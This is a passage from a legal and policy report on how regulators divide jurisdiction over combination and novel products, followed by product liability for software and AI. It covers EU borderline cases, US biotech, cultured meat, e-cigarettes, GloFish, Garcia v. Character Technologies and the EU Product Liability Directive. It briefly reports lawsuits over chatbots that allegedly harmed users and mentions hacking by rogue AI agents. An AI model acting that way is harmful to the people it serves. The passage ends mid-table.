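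2. It asks a national medicines authority or EMA for a scientific opinion on the substance's quality and safety, including the benefit or risk of putting it in the device. It must go to EMA if the substance comes from human blood or plasma, or is of a type that only the EU-wide procedure can authorise.
3. The medicines authority has 210 days to reply, counted from when it receives all the necessary documents.
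4. The notified body makes the final decision, but it may not issue the certificate if the opinion is unfavourable.

The manufacturer must also tell the notified body before changing the substance or how it is made. The notified body then consults the medicines authority, which has 60 days to respond and can again block approval.

This gives the medicines authority a veto over a product it does not regulate, which is more power than an FDA centre has when it advises the lead centre. The authority has no such veto over devices that consist entirely of substances the body absorbs and that work only because the body absorbs them. It has 150 days to give an opinion on these devices, and the notified body need only give that opinion "due consideration". This is odd, because an absorbed substance looks more like a drug than a coated stent does.

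Consultation also works in the other direction. When medicines law governs a combined product, Article 117 of the Regulation can require the company to show that the device part complies with device law, in some cases by getting an opinion from a notified body. Medicines authorities used to review both parts themselves. The drug-industry association EFPIA (2025) surveyed companies and reported that they could not get scientific advice on the combined product and had trouble changing existing products. It wants a single body to be accountable for the whole review. EFPIA's members pay for the extra step, so they have an interest in removing it, but the lack of advice is still a weakness because a company can satisfy each reviewer without either having told it how to test the parts together.

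### The rule for cases of doubt

Some products meet both the definition of a medicine and another definition. A capsule, for example, can be a food and also lower cholesterol. In Genus, the D.C. Circuit resolved an overlap of this kind by giving priority to the more specific device definition. EU legislators instead gave priority to medicines law when they added Article 2(2) to Directive 2001/83 in 2004. Under that article, medicines law applies "in cases of doubt", where a product may meet both the definition of a medicine and that of a product covered by other EU law.

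The wording does not specify what the doubt must be about. Officials might be sure that a product meets both definitions but unsure which law to apply, or they might be unsure whether it is a medicine. The European Court of Justice had to choose between these readings in Hecht-Pharma.

In September 2002 Hecht-Pharma, a German wholesaler, began selling capsules of fermented red rice as a food supplement. Each contained 1.33 mg of monacolin k, which is the same substance as lovastatin, a prescription drug for high cholesterol. A customer who followed the label would take at most 4 mg a day, but the recommended dose of lovastatin is 10 to 80 mg. That December the district authority in Lüneburg banned the capsules as an unauthorised medicine.

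A German appeal court upheld the ban. It accepted that nobody had demonstrated a pharmacological effect with certainty, but it thought Article 2(2) required only that the capsules *could* be a medicine. It also worried about safety, because people take supplements without supervision and often exceed the recommended amount, and drugs of this type can harm the muscles and kidneys.

The European Court of Justice rejected the appeal court's reading in January 2009. It held that Article 2(2) applies only to products that already meet the definition of a medicine, and determines which law then prevails. Medicines law therefore does not apply to a product until someone has scientifically established that it is a medicine by function, even if nobody can rule the possibility out. In support, the judges reasoned that the Directive is meant to protect the free movement of goods as well as health, so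 courts should not read it in a way that creates trade barriers entirely out of proportion to the health benefit.

The Court ruled on the tie-break again in January 2023. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it confirmed that the tie-break covers medicines by presentation as well as by function. It also held that if science has not established how a product mainly works, the product is neither a device nor a medicine by function. Medicines law then covers the product only if the seller presents it as a treatment. Otherwise neither law covers it, and the tie-break cannot change that because it applies only to products that meet the definition of a medicine.

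Where it does apply, the tie-break stops a company from escaping medicines law by showing that its drug is also a food. But it also means that some fairly harmless products need a marketing authorisation because they just meet the definition of a medicine, while similar products that narrowly miss it do not. The tie-break also depends on one regime being clearly stricter than the other. Medicines law is clearly stricter than food law, but it would be harder to say which regime is stricter when banking and pharmacy rules both apply to one AI agent.

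Hecht-Pharma reduces the over-regulation by leaving consumers with more of the uncertainty. Until an authority has its evidence, people can buy capsules that no official has checked for effectiveness, and the appeal court's point about overdoses was sensible. Still, the ruling seems right, because there is some doubt about almost any supplement with an active ingredient, and the German reading would have let officials ban a large part of the market without proof. Food law continues to apply to the capsules in the meantime.

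### A medicine in Finland and a device in France

Hecht-Pharma complained that Austria classified its capsules as food. The Court accepted that national classifications could continue to differ, since one country's authority may consider an effect proven when another's does not. *Laboratoires Lyocentre*, decided in 2013, raised the same problem for devices.

Lyocentre made Gynocaps, a capsule for imbalances in vaginal bacteria. EU Law Radar's *Case C-109/12, Lyocentre* traces its history. The capsule had been on sale in Finland since 1984, and after 2006 the company sold it there as a CE-marked device. It was also sold as a device in Austria, Spain, Italy and France. In 2008 the Finnish medicines authority decided that it was a medicine. FDAnews' *EU Borderline Product Decision Cements Challenges for Devicemakers* links the change to a similar product that the authority had already classified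 as a medicine.

The Court ruled that one member state may classify a product as a medicine while another classifies it as a device. A CE mark therefore does not guarantee that every country will keep accepting the product as a device, even after years of sales. Gielen and Essink (2013), in *The tricky business of drug/device classification in the EU*, add that the judgment gives manufacturers no further guidance on borderline products.

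The judges were less tolerant of differences within one country. According to an account on LexBlog, they held that a member state cannot, in principle, treat one product as a medicine and another as a device if both have the same active substance and work in the same way. National courts may allow an exception if one of the products has another characteristic relevant to the definition of a device. It was therefore reasonable for Finland to want to treat Gynocaps like its competitor, even though this put it at odds with four other countries.

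### Guidance, the manual and Commission decisions

The EU's main response has been to get national authorities to agree in advance. Their representatives meet in the Medical Device Coordination Group, which the European Commission chairs. The group's *Guidance on borderline between medical devices and medicinal products* (2024), known as MDCG 2022-5, explains the legal tests and gives examples. A separate borderline manual records what the group's specialists think about the status of particular products.

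Neither document is binding, but the European Commission encourages notified bodies to follow the group's guidance because it reflects how the authorities have agreed to read the law and the Court often refers to it. Citeline's *Device/Drug Borderline* notes that the guidance still leaves some difficult decisions to the manufacturer.

Article 4 of the European Union regulation allows the Commission to make a binding decision on whether a product, or a group of products, meets the definition of a device. The Commission can act on its own initiative and must act if a member state makes a properly substantiated request. It first consults the Coordination Group and, where medicines are involved, EMA. For a product like Gynocaps, this could replace five national answers with one.

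Article 4 gives manufacturers no right to demand a decision from the Commission, whereas American companies can file a Request for Designation. The Commission's power is also "without prejudice" to Article 2(2), so it presumably cannot remove a product from medicines law if that article's tie-break puts it there.

### What the current reforms change

The EU is replacing its medicines legislation. The European Parliament gave the reform final approval on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The package includes a new Directive that repeals Directive 2001/83, which contains the present text of the tie-break. Taylor Wessing expects the accompanying Regulation to apply from 2028 (*The 2026 pharma package*, 2026), and member states must still write the new Directive into national law.

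Under the Commission's original proposal, EMA would give scientific recommendations on whether a borderline product still in development is a medicine, according to Citeline's *EU Proposal Seeks To Address Borderline Product Classification ‘As Early As Possible’*. Early advice would help a company avoid learning the answer after decades of sales, as Lyocentre did, though national authorities might still disagree with the recommendation.

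The European Commission has also proposed revising device law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) followed an evaluation in which companies and other interested parties called for more centralised governance. Under the proposal, EMA would help national authorities coordinate on borderline cases, and panels of outside experts would advise on more regulatory decisions. But member states would remain responsible under what the Commission calls the "decentralised approach".

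## How agencies share a product, and what happens when none covers it

When a stent concerns two of FDA's centres, an office within the agency decides which one leads. No equivalent office exists for a product that concerns both FDA and the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The two agencies apply different statutes and report to different cabinet secretaries, so they have to negotiate a division of the work. No agreement between them can give either one a power that Congress withheld. In some cases neither agency has the power to regulate a product, or the one that has it chooses not to act.

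### Dividing biotechnology by use

In 1984 the White House set up a working group to decide whether existing laws could deal with genetically engineered products, including microbes that companies wanted to release outdoors. The group concluded that they mostly could, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). It expected existing laws to protect the public sooner than new legislation. A single new statute also looked impractical, because engineered products ranged from medicines to pesticides and different agencies already regulated those uses. Agencies could use their existing powers to impose the extra requirements that some microbes needed.

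Under the framework, officials first consider a product's use to decide which agency regulates it, as they do for ordinary products. If the use falls under one agency, that agency handles the product alone. If it falls under several, the framework designates a lead agency and calls for combined or coordinated reviews. For microbes released outdoors for purposes other than killing pests, officials also consider whether the organism combines genetic material from different genera and whether any of the material comes from a pathogen.

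| Product | Lead or only agency | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Human drugs, devices and biological products | FDA | None |
| Foods and food additives | FDA | USDA, for meat and poultry |
| Plants and animals | USDA | FDA, where there is a food use |
| Microbes used as pesticides | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | USDA, if the microbe needs one of its permits |

Suppose a company engineers a bacterium to kill beetles on potato plants. EPA is the lead agency because the bacterium is used as a pesticide. If the bacterium can also harm plants, the company needs a USDA permit before shipping or releasing it. FDA may also become involved over residues in food. A stent company gets one combined decision from FDA, but this company may need decisions from several agencies because EPA cannot waive a permit that another agency's statute requires.

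The lead agency for outdoor experiments with non-pesticide microbes depended mainly on who funded them. If a federal agency funded the trial, that agency usually led, while EPA reviewed commercial research. Two identical field trials could therefore go to different agencies because of their funding, which has little to do with what the microbe might do in the soil.

A committee of senior officials, the Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, was supposed to keep the agencies consistent. It helped them agree to use consistent definitions as far as their statutes allowed and to make their scientific reviews equally rigorous, but it could not enforce either principle. Hoffmann (1989) finds the committee weaker than a board that officials had proposed earlier, because the board would have had powers to supervise and review, while the committee could only coordinate. (Britain's digital regulators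 also work together through a forum that cannot overrule its members.) The framework allowed the agencies to use somewhat different definitions of "release into the environment" for the time being, although that phrase helped determine which experiments needed review.

A year after the framework came out, Fogelman pointed out that none of the laws it relied on had been written with biotechnology in mind, so each had deficiencies. Overlapping jurisdictions could encourage companies to shop for the most convenient agency, especially since a delayed approval could mean missing a whole growing season. There were also gaps that no agency covered and areas where responsibility was unclear.

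The framework has nevertheless lasted. When the White House ordered a revision in July 2015, it told EPA, FDA and USDA to clarify their roles, not to replace the framework. It conceded that the system's complexity made it hard for the public to understand how officials judged safety, and hard for smaller companies to find their way through. That is a fairly serious criticism after 29 years, since naming lead agencies was partly meant to make the system easier to follow. Still, the framework immediately gave most products a regulator, while a new statute might have taken years.

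### Handing over cultured meat at harvest

Companies grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks, without slaughtering the animal. FDA and USDA both had a plausible claim to regulate it, and people in the field argued hotly over which agency should, according to the FDA Law Blog's *USDA and FDA Publish the Terms of Their Joint Regulation*. The agencies announced a compromise in November 2018 and published a formal agreement in March 2019.

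FDA and USDA divided oversight of meat grown from animal cells by stage of production instead of choosing a lead agency. FDA oversees the collection of cells from the animal, their storage in cell banks, and their growth and differentiation into the types of cell found in meat. USDA takes over at harvest, when the company removes the cells from the tank, and oversees processing and labelling. The agreement applies to species whose meat USDA inspects, chiefly livestock and poultry.

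In Quality Assurance Magazine's *USDA and FDA Announce Formal Agreement to Regulate Livestock and Poultry Cell-Cultured* products, FDA deputy commissioner Frank Yiannas defended the arrangement as a way to use each agency's expertise. The arrangement also spares officials the hardest part of FDA's combination-product test, which is deciding whether cell growth or meat processing contributes more to the product or creates more of the risk. Inspectors can see harvest happen and companies can record it, so there should be few disputes about which agency is in charge on a given day.

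This arrangement is weakest at the handover. Contamination that begins in the tank may be discovered only in the packaged meat, when a different agency is responsible, so the two agencies must share what they know. The arrangement also requires a process that runs in one direction. The hypothetical subscription assistant's morning of work has no point like the harvest, at which the pharmacy regulator could hand over to the financial regulator.

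### E-cigarettes and the seller's claims

FDA and USDA could share regulation of cultured meat because each already had authority over part of the process. FDA also believed it had authority over e-cigarettes, but lost it in court.

An e-cigarette heats a liquid containing nicotine into a vapour that the user inhales. NJOY had imported e-cigarettes since 2007. In April 2009 FDA refused entry to one of its shipments, arguing that the products were unapproved drug-device combinations. NJOY replied that it sold them for "smoking pleasure" and did not claim that they treated anything.

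The D.C. Circuit's *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010) explains why that reply mattered. In 1996, FDA tried to regulate ordinary cigarettes as drug-device combinations. FDA may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective, and the agency had found tobacco products dangerous, so drug law would have required it to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws about tobacco since 1965 on the assumption that sales would continue. The Supreme Court therefore held in 2000 that FDA could not regulate tobacco products as drugs unless the seller made therapeutic claims. In 2009, Congress filled the resulting gap with the Tobacco Control Act, which covers any product "made or derived from tobacco" but excludes drugs and devices.

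NJOY's e-cigarettes used nicotine from tobacco plants. In December 2010, the D.C. Circuit held that the same limit applied, so FDA could regulate e-cigarettes as drugs or devices only if the seller claimed a therapeutic benefit. Otherwise they were tobacco products. The seller's claims could therefore change which set of rules applied to the same liquid.

Judge Merrick Garland reached the same result for a different reason. He thought the Supreme Court had been discussing products that contain tobacco, and that its reasoning did not fit pure nicotine because FDA had already approved nicotine gum and patches and might approve a safe e-cigarette. He also noted that, on NJOY's reading, a syringe filled with nicotine would be a tobacco product. But the phrase "derived from" in the 2009 Act persuaded him. Garland's objection to the majority is a good one, but accepting it would not have changed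 the outcome for NJOY.

#### Five years without federal rules

The majority was not much troubled by the prospect of a gap because it reasoned that FDA could use its authority under the Tobacco Control Act to reduce any harm from e-cigarettes. The majority was right about FDA's powers but optimistic about how soon FDA could use them. The Act applied immediately only to cigarettes, cigarette tobacco, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco. For anything else, FDA first had to issue a regulation "deeming" the product to be covered.

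FDA announced in a letter of 25 April, *Regulation of E-Cigarettes and Other Tobacco Products* (2011), that it would not appeal and that it planned such a rule. The agency took three years to propose the rule and two more to finish it. The final rule, *Deeming Tobacco Products To Be Subject to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2016), took effect on 8 August 2016.

In the meantime, FDA could act against a seller who made therapeutic claims, and some states banned sales to minors. But federal tobacco law set no minimum age for buying an e-cigarette, and manufacturers did not have to register, disclose ingredients or get permission before selling a new product. Mitch Zeller, who ran FDA's tobacco centre, said in a press release that e-cigarettes and the other products covered by the rule "had gone largely unregulated" (DentistryIQ, *FDA to ban sale of e-cigarettes to minors*, 2016).

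The e-cigarette market grew quickly. In *National and State-Specific Unit Sales and Prices for Electronic Cigarettes, United States*, Wang, Coats and colleagues (2018) used checkout data from shops to show that average monthly sales rose from 667 units per 100,000 people in 2012 to 1,547 in 2016. A unit was one device, one bottle of liquid or a pack of five cartridges. The price of a rechargeable device fell by 48% over the same period. These figures understate the market because they leave out online sales and specialist vape shops. *Trends in Unit Sales of Flavored and Menthol Electronic Cigarettes* found that the number of distinct products rose from 195 to 565, and the flavoured share from 11% to 44%. *Evolution of Electronic Cigarette Brands From 2013-2014 to 2016-2017* reports that large tobacco companies began entering the business in 2012.

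Teenagers also took up e-cigarettes. In a national school survey analysed by Singh, Arrazola and colleagues in *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students*, the share of high-school students who had used one in the past month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16.0% in 2015. Changes to the survey's e-cigarette questions during those years may have affected the numbers, but they seem unlikely to explain a tenfold rise.

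Buyers knew little about what they were inhaling. A study cited in FDA's 2016 rule found that 74% of 159 sweet-flavoured liquids contained diacetyl or acetyl propionyl, two flavouring chemicals that are dangerous to inhale. Nearly half of those liquids could expose a user to more than the recommended workplace limit.

#### How much the gap explains

The missing rule does not explain the whole rise, since legal coverage alone did not bring teenage use under control. High-school e-cigarette use fell to 11.3% in 2016, the year FDA's authority began, according to the 2017 *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students*. But it rose to 20.8% in 2018, as *Use of Flavored E-Cigarettes and the Type of E-Cigarette Devices Used* reports, and was 14.1% in 2022, according to Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues (2023) in *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands*.

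One reason is that FDA's authority at first changed little about what shops sold. Nearly every e-cigarette needed FDA's permission under the new rule, but FDA gave manufacturers time to apply and expected many to keep selling in the meantime. According to *The Reshaping of the E-Cigarette Retail Environment*, FDA issued its first refusals in August 2021 and its first authorisation that October. That was almost eleven years after the court told FDA which law to use.

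Whether the gap did harm overall is also disputed. Cigarette smoking among high-school students fell from 15.8% to 9.3% between 2011 and 2015, and their total tobacco use hardly changed, so some may have vaped instead of smoking. A study by Friedman found that teenage smoking fell more slowly in states that had restricted e-cigarette sales to minors, though FDA thought the study had several problems. FDA cited contrary evidence from a pooled analysis, in which smokers who also used e-cigarettes were less likely to quit. The gap more clearly deprived FDA of information. Drug law would have required evidence before sale, and tobacco law would at least have required ingredient lists, but FDA had neither for most e-cigarettes for more than five years.

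The court's dividing line still applies. According to the FDA's *Tobacco Product Regulation*, nicotine products sold for therapeutic purposes go to the drug centre, and others fall under tobacco law. A company that says its product helps people quit smoking must therefore prove it, while a competitor can sell much the same product for pleasure and let customers judge for themselves whether it helps them quit. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FDA Acts to Protect Public Health by Extending Authority over Tobacco Products* (2011) called the ruling a loophole for manufacturers who wanted to add nicotine to other products.

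### GloFish and the decision not to regulate

GloFish are aquarium fish that carry a gene from a fluorescent coral and glow under a black light. When Yorktown Technologies prepared to sell the first ones, altered zebra fish, in 2003, it was unclear which agency should review them. The 1986 framework made USDA the lead agency for engineered animals and gave FDA a role when they were used for food, but GloFish were pets. FDA could still claim authority over them because it treats DNA inserted into an animal as an animal drug. It later used that authority to approve a genetic change that makes goats produce an anticoagulant in their milk.

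In December 2003, a few days after California banned the fish, FDA issued a three-sentence statement on them. It reasoned that people did not eat tropical aquarium fish, and that there was no evidence the modified ones threatened the environment more than the ordinary zebra fish that shops had long sold. It therefore found "no reason to regulate these particular fish", as quoted in Practical Fishkeeping's *FDA will not regulate GM fish*.

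Critics objected less to the fish than to how FDA had reached its decision. In The Christian Science Monitor's *GloFish zoom to market*, the director of a Pew-funded biotechnology research group asked how anyone could know the fish were safe unless somebody had looked at data. Yorktown's Alan Blake maintained that FDA's review was thorough, but a three-sentence statement gave outsiders no way to check. The Center for Food Safety's *CFS Sues FDA to Regulate Genetically Engineered GloFish* warned of a precedent for every engineered animal, whether food or pet. The challengers lost, and the judge declined to alter the judgment in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *International Center for Technology Assessment v. Thompson*.

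The worry about precedent had some basis. The Seattle Times' *GloFish makes waves in gene pool, raising questions about ethics, safety* (2004) reported that a shop near Chicago was already selling another glowing fish, a medaka, that no American regulator had reviewed. In 2012 Yorktown added a glowing green tetra. The case for not regulating zebra fish had rested partly on the fact that they come from southern Asia and do not survive long in cooler American waters. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Genetically modified pet fish worries Florida environmentalists* (2012) reports that environmentalists and some experts thought the tetra differed in this respect.

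FDA has since made its restraint more systematic. Developers generally need approval before selling an engineered animal, but FDA may excuse them after reviewing the risks of the particular change and its intended use. FDA's *Intentional Genomic Alterations (IGAs) in Animals* now lists 34 GloFish lines, including danios and angelfish, for which the agency expects no application. FDA says that a listing is not a legal finding of safety and that it may revisit a decision if it learns of new risks. It also plans to publish a summary of what it reviewed for products meant for food or the first of their kind, if the developer agrees. This largely addresses the complaint about data, though outsiders still learn little about most of the fish.

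### Where gaps come from

E-cigarettes and GloFish went unregulated for different reasons, and the remedies differ as well.

NJOY stayed outside drug law because its legal category depended on what its seller claimed about it. Any seller, including the seller of an AI assistant, can avoid a rule like this by not making the claims that trigger it. European medicines law is harder to avoid this way because it can also classify a product as a medicine by its function.

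Other gaps arise because legislators write a statute before a product exists, or with older products in mind. Fogelman made this complaint about biotechnology. The Tobacco Control Act had a milder version of the problem. E-cigarettes had been on sale for two years when Congress passed it, but it immediately covered only four older categories. Congress did let FDA add products without a new law. FDA's 2016 rule also covers future products that meet the definition of a tobacco product, such as a tobacco-derived nicotine spray that is not a drug, so FDA should not have to write another rule to add them.

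FDA had the power to regulate GloFish and chose not to use it, and it has so far made the same choice with AI systems that renew prescriptions. Legislation giving the agency another power would not help much, because it could decline to use that one too. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and say what would change its mind would be more useful.

There is a reasonable case for leaving some gaps open. Reviews cost companies money and take officials' time, and an agency that reviews every glowing fish has fewer staff to review animals that people will eat. Early rules may also suit the first product badly and then apply to every later one. Restraint seems to have been reasonable for GloFish, because people had years of relevant experience with ordinary zebra fish and FDA could demand an application if that experience proved misleading.

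E-cigarettes were a worse candidate for delayed regulation. Nicotine is addictive, so a later rule cannot simply undo the effects on people who have already started using it, and FDA could not intervene quickly because it had to write a regulation first. The delay also made intervention harder, because by 2016 hundreds of products were already on sale and manufacturers and smokers had come to depend on them. This is partly why FDA let sales continue while it reviewed the applications.

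## How courts decide whether software is a product or a service

Someone whose e-cigarette injured them during those years could still sue the manufacturer, because courts hear claims for compensation whether or not a regulator oversees the product. But judges then have to decide for themselves whether a product or a service caused the injury. The victim may be able to recover without proving that anyone was careless if it was a product, but usually has to prove carelessness if it was a service. Software has features of both, and American courts were traditionally reluctant to call it a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts.

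### What the label changes

Defective products are subject to strict liability, while services are usually subject to negligence, which also requires the claimant to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, as one cracked bottle in a batch does. It has a design defect if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker fails to disclose a risk it knew or should have known about. Strict liability and negligence overlap in practice, and Epstein Becker Green points out that design and warning claims can still depend on whether the company acted reasonably.

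Strict liability helps claimants most when a product has a manufacturing defect. Software rarely has one because every copy is the same. Herbosch's proposal to count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect would move many AI cases into this category, where defendants are liable even if they took reasonable care.

Suppose the invented subscription assistant orders tablets at double the usual strength and the customer falls ill. In a product claim, the customer would argue that the design was unsafe because the assistant did not check the order against earlier prescriptions. In a negligence claim, the customer would also have to show that the provider should have foreseen such a mistake and did too little to prevent it, and most of the evidence about that is in the provider's files. Defendants contest these points. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI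 argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### American tests for mixed transactions

In *Bonebrake v. Cox* (1974), a federal appeals court had to decide whether a contract to supply and install bowling-alley equipment was a sale of goods. If it was, the Uniform Commercial Code applied. The Code is a model statute on commercial transactions, and nearly every state has adopted its rules on sales. It gives people who buy from a merchant an implied warranty that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, which they can enforce without proving negligence.

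The court looked at the contract's predominant purpose. Hiring an artist to paint a picture is mainly a service, even though the customer takes home a canvas, while a water heater sold with installation is mainly a sale of goods. The bowling equipment was more like the water heater, so the Code applied. Courts have since used the test in some tort claims for injury.

The predominant-purpose test works much like FDA's search for a primary mode of action, and it has a similar weakness, since a minor part of the deal may cause the harm. In *Anthony Pools v. Sheehan* (1983), a homeowner slipped off the side of his new pool's diving board because the non-slip surface did not reach the edge. Building a pool is mainly a service, so under that test he would have had no warranty. Maryland's highest court instead applied the law of goods to the diving board, the part that allegedly caused the harm.

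The 2022 amendments to the Code, which apply only in states that adopt them, combine the two approaches. A "hybrid transaction" is a single deal that includes a sale of goods together with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of something other than goods. If the goods predominate, the sales rules apply to the deal, though other law may still govern the remaining parts. If they don't, the sales rules about the goods themselves, such as warranties, still apply, but those about the deal as a whole, such as contract formation, do not.

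It is hard to predict whether a court would classify an AI assistant as a product or a service. Goods are movable things, and a customer who uses the assistant over the internet may receive none. Courts looking for the predominant purpose consider, among other things, the wording of the contract and the supplier's usual business, so a provider could make a service classification more likely by describing the subscription as a service. A test based on the part that caused the harm is harder to manipulate, but courts can apply it only after an injury, when it is clear which part failed. It therefore does not help an official decide who should inspect the assistant before sale.

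### Garcia and the line between design and expression

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied product liability law to an AI chatbot. The Character A.I. app lets users talk with chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it at 14 and later paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims.

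Florida's courts take their strict-liability rule from a summary of American tort law that doesn't define "product" and gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The judge therefore looked at how other courts had treated intangible things. They had generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. One declined to extend strict liability to the words and pictures in *Dungeons & Dragons* materials, and another rejected a claim that a video game had inspired a stabbing. But a Florida trial court had accepted that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product when a man alleged that the app had distracted a driver, who then hit him. His complaint was about how the app worked rather than any ideas it contained.

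Some of Garcia's allegations concerned what the characters had written about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app's design, alleging that it did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems or filter out indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the negligence claim proceed too, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

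The ruling carries limited weight as precedent. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and she made no finding that the app was defective. In July 2025, she refused to certify the question for an early appeal (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Character.AI has since settled (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026), so the case is unlikely to produce a verdict or appeal decision for other courts to follow.

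The line between design and expression may also be hard to maintain. One can separate a book's words from the printed object, but a chatbot's design generates its words, so a lawyer can describe nearly any harmful sentence as a design failure. Google argues the reverse in a motion in another suicide case, contending that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability at all, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Either position would remove most of the distinction that the Florida judge drew.

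Claims about an agent's actions should be easier to classify. A transfer out of a savings account is not an idea or an expression, so a claim about a mistaken transfer looks more like the Lyft case than the *Dungeons & Dragons* one. Claims about what an agent tells its user would still raise the harder question of whether product liability covers ideas and expression.

Garcia also matters to companies that supply models to other firms. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but the judge let the product claims against it proceed. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that any company supplying a model for someone else's app could become strictly liable for the app's harms. That may read too much into the decision, because the plaintiff alleged that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app,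 which a company that merely sells access to a standard model might not do. Still, nearly all commercial agents run on a few companies' models, so even a modest extension of the ruling would affect most of the industry.

### The American cases of 2026

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats Garcia as confirmation that courts are extending design-focused analysis from social media to standalone AI systems, but later cases are less clear.

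In the most prominent case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman alleged that social media features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her as a child. The judge refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, because a jury could treat the design of an algorithm as the company's own conduct. The jury found for her in March 2026. A later ruling left the verdict standing, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

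SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the plaintiff in a social media case won on negligence, and that the court was unwilling to extend California's product-liability doctrine to social media. This account is narrower and probably better than Epstein Becker Green's, which concludes that a jury has now applied product-liability logic to algorithms. The case shows that a jury will blame a company for its design choices, but it is weak evidence that software is legally a product. It also suggests that the classification matters less when a claimant has good evidence of carelessness.

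The suits against OpenAI have mostly produced procedural rulings. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the order that began the coordination did not address the merits. In a related federal case, over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit because a similar one was under way in state court. Courthouse News reports that the judge refused. Claims of strict liability for design and failure to warn can therefore continue, but the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes it as unclear whether strict liability will apply to language models.

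People harmed by what a chatbot says sometimes have another route. In July 2026 Google failed to escape a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Lawyers also combine theories so that a case can survive losing one of them. A suit filed in November over a 13-year-old's use of Google's Gemini, which EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) summarises from the plaintiff's side, alleges defective design, failure to warn and negligence. It adds a claim under a new California law on companion chatbots. (Suits that accuse a chatbot of practising a profession without a licence raise different questions.)

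### The AI LEAD Act

Legislators could settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed this in September 2025 in the AI LEAD Act, which would also create a federal right to sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. Businesses that deploy a system could be liable too, mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused it.

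The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The idea was evidently still a proposal at the end of September 2026. Senators from both parties were then calling for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, partly because of hacking by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Any bill the current Congress has not passed lapses in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. States may act sooner. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable, as the title of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* indicates.

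### Software under the new EU directive

In its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), the EU has already defined software as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. A subscription assistant is therefore a product even if its provider's contract calls it a service. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

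An agent that went on sale in November 2026 falls under the previous 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A later update could bring the agent under the new rules if the update counts as a substantial modification. Courts may have trouble deciding when that has happened with software that changes every few weeks.

The directive still excludes services as such and mere information. The European Court of Justice ruled on information in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. American courts treat ideas and expression similarly.

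The Court has been willing to separate a product from the service that includes it. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites the Court's 2001 *Veedfald* judgment for the principle that liability for services depends on fault. The case also illustrates an exception. A hospital flushed a donor kidney with a defective fluid, which made the kidney unusable. The Court held that product liability could cover the fluid even though the hospital had used it while providing a medical service.

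#### An agent that calls another company's service

The directive's treatment of digital services matters most for agents. A digital service is a "related service", and therefore a component of a product, if it is integrated into or connected with the product so that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. One of the legislators' examples is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system.

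If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the product's manufacturer is liable. The component's manufacturer is also liable if the main manufacturer had control over adding the component. Control includes authorising or consenting to the component's connection. But according to the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible.

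For the subscription assistant, this would probably work as follows:

| What the assistant relies on | Likely treatment | Who may be strictly liable |
|---|---|---|
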